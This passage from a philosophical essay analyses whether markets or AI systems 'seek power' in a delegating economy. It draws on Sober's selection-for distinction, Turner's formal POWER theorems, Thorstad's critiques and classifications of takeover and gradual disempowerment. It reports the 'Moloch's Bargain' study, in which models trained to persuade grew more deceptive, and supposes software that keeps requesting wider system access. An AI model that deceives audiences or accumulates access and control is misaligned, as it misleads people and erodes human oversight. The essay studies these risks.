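Some of the winners in Critch's competition might not be seekers in Carlsmith's sense. A company with a fixed rule to reinvest all its profits will outgrow an equally profitable company that pays dividends, even if nobody in it has thought about power. But a company that deceives its rivals about its plans needs to know something about what they believe and how they would react if they found out. Critch's claim about who wins the competition could therefore be true of companies that follow simple rules, while his claim about deception probably requires planners.

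### Disempowerment without a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales also separates what happens to people from what AI systems try to do. He defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power, and says that people could lose power in other ways. A group of humans could use AI to seize control from everyone else, or the spread of AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand and shape it.

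AI systems could also gain power without anyone else losing it. Bales compares this to a researcher who cures cancer and gets rich. She can now do more, but so can the people whose health improves. Power over other people is different, because one person can't dominate without another being dominated. An argument that people must lose power because AI will gain it confuses these two kinds of power.

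Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination is when AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- Incapacitation is when people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves.
- Disenfranchisement is when people lose their influence over the direction of civilisation.

The delegating economy could produce the last of these without the other two. In the version where human-run firms still grow at 2% a year, their owners become much richer, and no AI system forces anyone to do anything. But people gradually stop deciding what most of the economy's capital is for. In Bales's more extreme example, humans keep Earth and live well there while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. He acknowledges that some people wouldn't call this disempowerment.

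He thinks takeover is most likely to disempower people radically if AI systems have "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods and on a large scale. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to take every resource it can, unlike one whose goal is to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute.

In his notes, however, Bales accepts that many systems with narrow goals could together leave humans without influence, even if none of them aimed at this. He also says that many systems each taking a small amount of resources could leave people without enough, as a plague of locusts can strip an area bare. He sets these cases aside because modelling how so many systems interact would need a paper of its own. His doubts about a takeover therefore tell us little about how likely these cases are, and they are the ones that Critch and Kulveit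 and colleagues worry about most.

### How classifications draw the line

Researchers who classify AI risks often put power-seeking AI and interactions between systems in separate categories. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, published by DeepMind researchers in 2022, sorts accounts of existential risk by their technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. It lists two paths, one through a misaligned power-seeking system and the other through the interaction of multiple systems.

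The technical causes are specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and a single account can involve both. In specification gaming, a system exploits a flaw in how its designers measure success. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that works in training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. Both are faults in an AI system, so even the path through many systems starts with a fault in at least one of them. This fits Christiano's reading of the production web better than Critch's. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is hard to place in this scheme, because they think people could lose control even if no AI system had either fault.

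*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* also puts misaligned power-seeking AI in its own category and attributes the danger to the incentives of capable, strategic agents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and says that no single agent or defining event causes it. By these standards, the delegating economy belongs with gradual loss of control.

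The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "loss of control" more narrowly. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the report uses the term to mean that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and that regaining control is costly or impossible. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that this could happen if systems learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Carlsmith's power-seekers would need these abilities.

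The delegating economy may not meet this definition at any point. Each manager can still switch off her firm's AI system, so every system remains under someone's control. But her firm would fall behind if she did, and switching off one system wouldn't change who makes the decisions in the rest of the economy. A definition applied to one AI system at a time can therefore fail to cover a loss of control that affects everyone.

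Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) classify loss of control as a malfunction, and the slow erosion of people's ability to run their own lives as a systemic risk. Most of their evidence for this erosion is about individuals. In one study, doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. They mention that such effects could build up across economic and political systems until they affect society as a whole, but call this "highly speculative". The report's writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

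Other researchers use "loss of control" more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that neither Bales nor Kulveit and colleagues frame their scenarios as "AI loss of control", but counts both as describing something similar. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by contrast, gives power-seeking AI a prominent place among the ways people could lose control. Researchers could therefore agree about everything that happens in the delegating economy but disagree about whether anyone has lost control of AI.

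Separate categories also make mixed cases hard to classify. If competition between ordinary companies gradually favours AI systems that seek power, and one of those systems eventually takes over, then the interaction of many systems and a single power-seeker are both part of the cause. DeepMind's scheme presents these as alternative paths, but Critch's fastest story includes both.

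## Whether control was selected for or only came along

The delegating firms in the worked example grow 5 percentage points a year faster than their rivals, but the example doesn't explain why. Perhaps AI systems cost less than managers, and firms that save money this way happen to end up with no humans in charge. Or perhaps AI control itself helps, since a system that can sign contracts on its own may close a deal before a rival's managers have read the offer. AI systems gain the same share of capital either way, but "power-seeking" seems to fit the second case better, because in that case AI control spreads by helping firms grow.

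### Sober's toy

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference with a child's toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010). Disks divide the toy into levels, and their holes get smaller toward the bottom. All the big balls in the toy are red, all the medium ones yellow and all the small ones green. When you shake the toy, only the green balls reach the bottom.

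Sober says there is selection of a trait when things with the trait do better on average than things without it, and selection for a trait when having it causes them to do better. His example is a toy in which balls fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. There is selection of small balls and of green balls, since these are the same balls, but there is selection for smallness only, because a big ball painted green would still get stuck.

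The same goes for hearts, which pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals with hearts did better than animals without them, so there was selection of both pumping and thumping, but presumably no selection for thumping.

The toy is slightly misleading about markets because it works as a filter. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, points out that selection doesn't have to remove anything. He imagines ten birds arriving on an island with plenty of food. One pair digests food twice as fast and so has more time to breed, but all the others raise young too. He also offers a computer game to replace the toy. Each blue ball makes two copies of itself per round and each red ball makes one, so after five rounds there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones. The delegating economy works like this, because the human-run firms can keep growing while their share falls. We can still ask which trait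 makes the winners multiply faster.

We could test whether control was selected for in the delegating firms by separating it from the savings. Suppose a firm keeps its AI software and all the savings, but a manager now makes the final decisions at no extra cost. If the firm still grows 5 points faster than its human-run rivals, control only came along with the savings. If it loses some of that advantage, control was contributing to its growth.

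### Measuring direct selection

Nobody can run that test on a whole economy, and biologists have the same problem with wild animals. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) introduced a statistical method for separating the effects of traits that tend to occur together.

Suppose a group of firms start with equal capital but differ in cheapness (how low a firm's costs are) and control (how many of its decisions AI systems make). We measure both traits in standard deviations from the average. Let w be the factor by which a firm's capital grows over some period, divided by the average factor, so that w averages 1.

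The selection differential, s, is how far a trait's average moves when we weight each firm by the capital it ends up with. The weighted average of a trait z is the average of wz. Since z averaged zero before weighting, s is the covariance of w and z. It measures how much the trait spread, but not whether the trait helped firms gain capital.

To find that out, we fit the equation

w = 1 + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + error

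Each β is a selection gradient, which measures how relative growth changes with one trait while the other stays fixed. If we multiply the equation by each trait in turn and take averages, we get

s₁ = β₁ + rβ₂

s₂ = rβ₁ + β₂

where r is the correlation between the traits. So a trait can spread through its own effect or through the effect of a trait it goes with. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, derives the general version, β = P⁻¹s, where P is the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. With two standardised traits, it becomes

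β₁ = (s₁ − rs₂)/(1 − r²)

β₂ = (s₂ − rs₁)/(1 − r²)

Suppose cheapness and control have a correlation of 0.8. Here are three economies in which this holds:

| Economy | Change in cheapness (s₁) | Change in control (s₂) | Direct effect of cheapness (β₁) | Direct effect of control (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

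In economy A, control spreads by 0.40 standard deviations without any direct selection, exactly as expected from its correlation with cheapness (0.8 × 0.50). In economy B, control spreads only a little more, but most of its spread comes from direct selection for control. Someone who watched only the spread of AI control would find it hard to tell the two economies apart.

In economy C, control directly slows a firm's growth but stays just as common, because its link with cheapness makes up for the harm. So selection can act on control even when the amount of control doesn't change.

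Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes a real case like this. Males of a water insect, *Sigara falleni*, interfere with each other's attempts to mate. In an experiment by the biologist Ulrika Candolin, bigger bodies helped males compete, while bigger claw-like segments on their front legs hindered them. Because big males also tend to have big leg segments, the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a separate test, females preferred males with bigger leg segments, so the trait that hindered males in competition helped them in courtship. Jeler thinks we should say that selection acts on a trait if the trait contributes to success by any route, even if another route cancels the effect. AI control might similarly help a firm make deals faster while putting off some of its customers.

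A trait's direct effect can even have the opposite sign from its apparent effect. Lande and Arnold used data on 94 bugs, 39 of them alive, that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than average, with a differential of −0.06. But thorax size had a gradient of 0.58, so a larger thorax seems to have helped a lot. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings, which had a gradient of −0.74.

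### What the regression can miss

This method corrects only for measured traits. Phillips and Arnold (1989), in *Visualizing Multivariate Selection*, call this the problem of unmeasured characters, and it could easily produce a false result about AI control.

Suppose the firms in economy B also differ in how good their managers are, which nobody recorded. Good managers make firms grow, with a gradient of 0.625, and they also tend to hand over more decisions and keep costs low. If management quality has a correlation of 0.8 with control and 0.64 with cheapness, we can set the direct effect of control to zero, keep the effect of cheapness at 0.10, and get

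s₁ = 0.10 + 0.64 × 0.625 = 0.50

s₂ = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.58

These differentials are the same as before. An economist who measured only cheapness and control would conclude that control was the main cause of growth, even though it had no effect on growth.

An experiment might help where more data on the same two traits wouldn't. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, gives the example of long-tailed widowbirds. If males with longer tails get more mates, the tails might attract females, or healthy males might grow long tails and attract females for some other reason. Malte Andersson cut some tails and glued extra length onto others, and found that the longer tails did bring more mates. A company with hundreds of similar branches could run a comparable experiment by choosing at random which ones let AI systems make the final decisions.

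The regression can also understate the importance of control. Svensson describes cases where two body measurements affect an animal's success only by changing how well it feeds. The measurements matter, but their gradients would be zero once we held feeding fixed. Suppose the firms in economy A lower their costs by handing decisions to AI, because they no longer need to pay managers. An extra standard deviation of control lowers costs by 0.8 standard deviations, which raises relative growth by 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.40. The gradient for control is still zero, because control affects growth only through costs.

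On Sober's definition, there is selection for control in that version of economy A, because control causes firms to succeed. There is no selection for control if the cheap software comes with automatic decision-making that a firm could turn off without losing the savings. The figures are the same in both cases, so "no direct selection" doesn't always mean that control only came along.

### Whether anything settles the question

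If the correlation between cheapness and control were perfect, the formulas would require dividing by zero. No firm would have one trait without the other, so no comparison between firms could separate their effects. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that such cases reveal a deep problem with natural selection. As Sober reconstructs it, their main argument has four premises:

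1. If there was selection for pumping blood but not for thumping, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true, such as that pumping would have spread without thumping if the two had come apart.
2. Those claims could be true only if selection had a mind that preferred pumping, or if there were laws about which traits there is selection for.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the circumstances.

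It follows that there was never selection for pumping rather than thumping. If the argument works, biologists can't find out which was selected for because there is no fact to find, and presumably the same is true of cheapness and control in a market where they always go together.

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, had already traced the problem to the intensionality of "selection for". Roughly, a statement is intensional if replacing one description with another that picks out the same things can make it change from true to false. Statements with verbs like "seek" are also intensional. You can seek the cheapest flight without seeking the noisiest one, even if they are the same flight. It is natural to think that only a mind could make this kind of distinction, so it is understandable that Fodor thought a mindless process would need laws to make it.

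Sober agrees that selection has no mind, and that there can be selection for pumping alone only if such claims about what would have happened are true. But he doesn't think dependence on circumstances rules out laws. The pull of gravity on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, and there are still laws of gravity. Evolutionary biology also has general models of the kind Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say can't exist. In a simple version of Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios, parents produce either all sons or all daughters. If mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and there are more males than females, there will be selection for producing daughters. Sober thinks this is a mathematical truth, so some people might not call it a law. But it supports claims about what would have happened, which is all Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument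 required of a law.

Sober's more basic reply is that "selection for" is a causal idea. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini grant that we can find out whether the whiskey or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. Biologists do the same when they disable one of two genes that always occur together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini wanted some further mechanism to connect a trait's causing success with selection for that trait. Sober answers that these are the same thing, so there is nothing for a mechanism to connect.

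I find no gap in this reply that would rescue the stronger argument.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini may not have meant to claim that there is no basis for telling traits that were selected for from traits that only came along. Why Evolution Is True's *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an “egregious misreading”* (2010) quotes a letter in which they deny saying this. According to Sober, Fodor also insisted that their real thesis was that there can't be a theory of selection for traits, although Sober thinks their book does make the stronger claim.

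The weaker thesis is only a minor objection here. Fodor compares it to the claim that there is no general theory of getting rich, because people get rich in so many ways. Even if he is right, a particular person may have got rich by inheriting a steel mill, and a particular firm may have grown because its AI system could sign contracts.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, also distinguishes between source laws, which describe what gives a trait its advantage, and consequence laws, which describe what follows from that advantage. The growth equation for the delegating firms is a consequence law. Under this equation, the firms take 92 years to reach half of all capital whether their 5-point advantage comes from low costs, control or both, so we can't use its forecasts to determine whether there was selection for control.

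### Deception in simulated markets

This question also comes up in an experiment with AI models, though the experiment concerns deception, not control. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them.

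One training method made the models more likely to write the messages the majority preferred and the reasoning that led to them. A second method, text feedback, also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims.

The results for text feedback are below. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version.

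| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

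The trained models won more often in all six rows of the table and deceived more in five, even though they were instructed to be truthful. (The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.) The gains also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

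So there was usually selection of deception, but it is much less clear that there was selection for it. In one example, the trained model said that a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't have preferred this one for being false. They may have liked the specific detail. If training rewards detail, and models that try to be specific sometimes make things up, then falsehood comes along with detail, as the green colour of the small balls came along with their size.

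Falsehood could still have helped indirectly, because a model that is free to invent details can always find an attractive one. The strongest sign is Qwen's result on social media, where the largest gain in the table came with nearly three times as much disinformation. But Llama gained engagement while spreading less disinformation. And when Qwen learned by the simpler method to write sales pitches, its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its win rate changed by only 0.08 points.

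El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and misbehaviour in eight of ten cases. But each case compares only three versions of a model, and a correlation wouldn't establish the cause. A better test would show audiences the same pitch with an invented detail, with an equally attractive true detail, and with no detail. If the pitches with invented and true details did equally well, and both beat the plain pitch, the audience was selecting for detail.

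Sometimes we can skip this kind of test because we know the rules. In the market that charged for tokens, Pilgrim and colleagues paid the same for right and wrong answers, so the market selected for short answers, and the mistakes were a side effect.

### What control might be for

If a practice or piece of software was selected for control, someone could go further and say that control is its function. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, discuss a popular theory on which a trait's function is the effect that led selection to favour it. Noses hold up glasses, but their function is to warm and filter the air. The bright colours of the male superb fairy wren attract both mates and wildlife photographers. The colours' function is to attract mates, whether or not any wren knows it, because that is why earlier wrens with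 bright colours left more descendants.

Suppose a bug makes one brand of AI business software ask for access to more of a firm's systems every month. Managers usually approve, so the AI gradually takes over more decisions. Firms that use the brand grow faster because the AI has this extra control, and other firms copy them by adopting it. On the selected-effect theory, the requests now have the function of gaining control, although no programmer intended this and nothing in the software represents control as a goal. If the brand had spread because it was cheap, the requests would not have had that function.

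A function is more than a tendency, because it provides a standard for success and failure. Software whose requests never get through would be malfunctioning, much like a heart that doesn't pump. A ball tends to roll downhill, but it hasn't failed at anything if it stops halfway.

But something can have a function without seeking anything. A cat's claws are for catching mice, but the cat does the seeking. The claws can't work out where the mice are or what to do if they escape. Similarly, the software might go on sending the same request every month, even to a manager who always refuses. The request's function depends on what similar requests achieved in the past, whereas a seeker acts on what it could achieve now.

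Seeking might still depend partly on functions. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander use functions to explain what thoughts are about, so on their view a desire for food may be about food partly because of what it was selected to do. But a desire is an inner state that guides behaviour, and the monthly requests involve no such state. The function would also belong to the requests, not to the competition that spread them.

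Christie and colleagues doubt that these functions explain as much as their defenders think. They argue that when a trait's advantage changes as the trait spreads, its function may leave out the most important part of the explanation. Suppose AI control speeds up deals, but its advantage disappears once delegating firms hold 60% of all capital. Saying that control is for making deals faster helps explain why firms began to delegate, but not why 40% of capital stays under human control. That depends on how the advantage falls as delegation spreads.

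They also complain that the usual definitions don't specify how much an effect must have contributed. Under one definition, any positive effect counts if leaving it out would make a model of the trait's evolution less accurate. By that standard, the monthly requests would count as being for gaining control even if control accounted for only a hundredth of the firms' advantage and low prices for the rest. Most people would want a stronger connection before calling something power-seeking.

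### Power as a means

Another objection is that even if control helps firms win, the market's "real" aim is growth. Control would then be only a means to growth, and the market would stop favoring AI control as soon as something else worked better.

This objection can't be enough on its own, because agents usually seek power as a means too. A politician who wants to become prime minister to reform the schools is still seeking office. Instrumental convergence also concerns power as a means, so if seeking power as a means didn't count, most of the AI systems that worry Carlsmith wouldn't be power-seekers.

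It also doesn't matter much that the market would stop favoring control if something else were more profitable. Someone saving for a house might stop if her aunt gave her one, but she was seeking money until then.

The objection would also rule out too much in biology. Every trait that selection favours helps its bearers survive or reproduce, so by the same reasoning a cat's claws would be for reproduction and not for catching mice. But the claws help the cat survive and reproduce because they help it catch mice. Similarly, we measure a firm's success in the market by its growth, and we can still ask what made it grow.

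It matters whether control is a means or a side effect. A driver who takes the motorway to get home sooner may burn more fuel, but she isn't seeking to burn fuel. If firms succeed because AI is cheap, and control comes with it, control is a side effect, like the fuel burned. If control wins them contracts or is how they cut their costs, it is more like the motorway, which is a means. Sober's distinction therefore plays part of the role for selection that the distinction between means and side effects plays for people.

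The comparison breaks down because the driver takes the motorway expecting it to be faster, whereas control spreads through a market because firms that already had it grew. Someone who thinks that seeking requires this kind of expectation has good reason to deny that the market seeks power, but equally good reason to deny that it seeks growth.

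## Whose power increases, and what the formal definitions require

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power-seeking mathematically, without referring to expectations. Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the definition because researchers disagreed about whether intelligent AI systems would tend to seek power or whether this worry came from imagining them as people. A market has no expectations, but it might still seek power in this sense. To find out, we have to decide whose power we are measuring.

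### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

The definition uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, a decision-maker is in one of a fixed set of states and chooses one of the actions available there. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total discounted reward.

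Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure how much power a state s gives, they consider many reward functions, work out how well an optimal policy would do from s under each one, and take the average. If V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s under the reward function R, then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

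The definition subtracts R(s) because the decision-maker can't change the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A decision-maker in a dead end stays there forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A decision-maker that can choose between two states, and stay in either for good, will pick the better one. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so a state that leads to this choice has a POWER of 2/3. With n lasting outcomes to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1), so three outcomes give 3/4.

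In one intermediate case, the decision-maker can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it must return on the step after each visit. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1. The second state is worth less to a patient decision-maker because the decision-maker can spend only every other step there.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. A robot that turns away from a dead end therefore seeks more POWER than one that enters it, even if a coin toss decided its direction.

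Seeking POWER isn't always the best way to get what you want. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn at random, the route to the state with less POWER is the better choice two times in three, because the other route is a detour for most goals.

### Choosing a decision-maker in the delegating economy

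The definition requires a decision-maker that is in some state and has actions to choose from, but it doesn't require a motive. In the worked example, the decision-maker could be a firm, a manager, an AI system or the market, and whether its power increases depends on which of these is chosen.

Firms fit the definition well. A firm's state includes its capital, staff and contracts, and it can choose whether to delegate to AI software. Suppose it could afford two lasting lines of business under human management, and the faster growth from delegating would pay for a third. Delegating would then give the firm a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3, so the firm seeks POWER by delegating, whatever its managers intend. But suppose the software could run only one of the three businesses, and the firm could never go back to human management. Delegating would then reduce the firm's POWER to 1/2 even as its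 capital grew, so a rising share of capital doesn't guarantee rising POWER.

The manager can lose POWER without doing anything. Suppose she can choose among three lasting outcomes for her firm: solvent and run by people, solvent and run by AI, or bankrupt. Her POWER is then 3/4. After her rivals delegate, a human-run firm can no longer stay solvent, so she has two outcomes left and a POWER of 2/3. POWER measures what she can bring about, whether or not she would ever want it. The calculation therefore treats bankruptcy like any other option, because a random reward function is as likely to give the highest reward to bankruptcy as to any other outcome.

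The AI system's POWER may rise a lot when the manager gives it authority. But the manager took that action, so the AI system didn't seek POWER by receiving the authority. The software that asks for more access every month takes the action itself. If managers usually approve, and the software can use the access, sending the request seeks more POWER than not sending it.

Adding up the capital that AI systems control is also misleading. If thousands of separate systems each run one firm, and those firms together hold half of all capital, no single system can decide what half the economy does. The systems would have that power only if they coordinated.

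An AI system may also be unable to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the decision-maker knows about. In one of their examples, an agent is in an unfamiliar environment with five final outcomes. With uniform random rewards, it scores 1/2 while acting at random, 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of them, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five. By this measure, however much money it handles, a program that always orders from the cheapest supplier regardless of the goal also scores 1/2.

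The market is the hardest case. We can let its states be the possible shares of capital that delegating firms might hold, rounded to make a finite list, but it is unclear what its actions would be. The growth equation takes the economy from each share to the next without any choice. Since only one thing can happen in each state, the only policy is also the optimal one, and its average reward is 1/2 when rewards are uniformly random. The market's POWER is therefore 1/2 whether AI systems control 1% of capital or 99%, which is the same as the POWER of a dead end.

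If we gave the market actions by saying that it "chooses" which firms to expand each year, it would have enormous POWER under the original definition, because some policy would send capital almost anywhere. But this case is like the lottery ticket. Capital builds up in the fastest-growing firms whatever goal we imagine for the market, so its score on the second version is still 1/2.

People can lose POWER without anything else gaining the same amount. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when POWER-seeking by one agent tends to disempower others.

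Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes two possible futures. In the first, thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's money and attention, and people can't get rid of them. In the second, highly intelligent agents collude to take power and resources from people. He ends both descriptions with "Humanity has effectively lost control of the future." His theorems about POWER apply mostly to the colluding agents. We can't use them to determine who gained control in the first future, and perhaps nobody did.

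### Decision procedures that can be steered

Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. Markets don't follow optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that a much weaker property than optimality is enough for a similar result.

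They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose we assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in some order. Death gets the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit gets it in the other four. Whenever an agent prefers death, we can make it prefer a fruit by swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's.

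A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if some rearrangement of its parameters turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For Pac-Man, n is 2. He can reach the fruit only by staying alive, which keeps more options open, so Turner and Tadepalli describe this as a tendency to seek power.

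The parameters don't have to be goals. In one of the paper's examples, a retargetable procedure takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses death if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses fruit. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random is also retargetable. Two of the outcomes are fruit, so fruit is always more likely than death and no parameter has to be changed to make it so. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable.

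Selection seems to meet this condition easily, because changing the circumstances changes which variants spread. Suppose people run some of the firms in an economy, AI system X runs others, and AI system Y runs the rest. Each group of firms starts with some capital. We consider all six ways of assigning annual growth rates of 7%, 4% and 2% to the three groups.

| Human-run firms | Firms run by X | Firms run by Y | Who eventually runs nearly all capital |
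|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4% | 2% | People |
| 7% | 2% | 4% | People |
| 4% | 7% | 2% | X |
| 2% | 7% | 4% | X |
| 4% | 2% | 7% | Y |
| 2% | 4% | 7% | Y |

AI systems end up in control in four of the six cases. The market is retargetable from human control to AI control with n = 2, as in the Pac-Man example.

But the result depends on how we classify firms. If we divide human-run firms into family businesses, partnerships and listed companies, and put all AI-run firms in one category, people end up in control in three quarters of cases. The theorem predicts a tendency toward whichever set has more members. In Pac-Man, the larger set also means more power, because a living player can still choose between the fruits. An economy run by X doesn't give the market more options than one run by people, so a larger set doesn't mean more power for the market.

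Turner and Tadepalli also say that retargetability is a property of a training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. In the economy, competition corresponds to the training process and AI systems to the policies. Suppose customers might pay for any one of eight tasks. AI software can do two of them without access to a firm's bank account, but needs access for the other six. If each task is equally likely to be the profitable one, then three times in four competition will favour software that gets access. This supports Christiano's worry that selection could produce influence-seekers.

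A process can also be hard to steer because it never finds the alternatives. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, most of the treasure lies outside the first room. A learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave that room, so changing the rewards for different treasures couldn't make it leave. Suppose the first room contains a key, and a better algorithm can explore the next few rooms, one of which contains a sword. Swapping their rewards is then enough to send the algorithm out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable. Similarly, a market can't select a kind of firm that nobody has founded, so its outcome should be easier to change if people keep trying new ways to run firms.

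### Thorstad's objections

The example with eight tasks assumes that each is equally likely to be the profitable one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks we can learn little from this kind of counting about what real agents will do. He imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the values this person places on the four acts, three quarters of the shuffles will favour doing something wrong. But that is no reason to expect a decent person to hurt her, even if we add more crimes to the list.

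Similarly, developers choose an AI system's rewards for a purpose, not at random. In the delegating economy, growth rates depend on what AI systems can do, what they cost and what customers want. To predict who will end up in control, we need to know those facts rather than count the possible orders of growth rates.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated Thorstad's objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. The objection therefore works best against people who treat the share of reward functions as a probability.

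*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) raises another objection, using an imaginary place called Dreamland. Dreamland replaces the single state in which an AI system is shut down with a large network of harmless states, in which the system does things like count sheep. The system can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If it can stay in any of 99 states there, Dreamland's POWER is 99/100 under uniform random rewards, well above the 2/3 of a state with two lasting outcomes.

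If most agents would choose Dreamland, developers could make them safe by offering it. If a sensible agent would instead see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states doesn't predict its choice. Dividing human-run firms into three categories made human control look more likely in the same artificial way.

This seems right about Dreamland but less damaging for money or computing power, which make possible outcomes that really differ. A firm with a billion dollars can build a hospital or a weapons factory, and for most goals, one would be better than the other. But this reply relies on a judgement that the theorems don't provide about which differences matter.

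Thorstad also argues that seeking POWER is compatible with good intentions. An agent could want to be in the best position to benefit humanity or save the whales. To show that seeking POWER would lead to catastrophe, we would have to show that agents want power enough to permanently disempower people for it. An agent that wants above all to be shut down could even seek power by shutting itself down. Turner and colleagues agree that POWER depends on which goals we average over, and that if the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

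Turner has become more cautious about applying the theorems to trained AI systems. He and Tadepalli note that rewards shape a system during training but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function may therefore be of little use in predicting what a trained system will do. Turner later added disclaimers about this to the original paper. In his 2022 dissertation, he estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless AI research changed course. By September 2024, he was no longer so pessimistic about technical alignment.

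### Agents that would adapt

We had to choose the decision-makers ourselves to calculate their POWER. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, proposes a way to find them by experiment. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Unlike the compression test of Orseau and colleagues, this definition depends on how a system would behave under other conditions as well as on its actual behaviour.

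Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on an icy floor with three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

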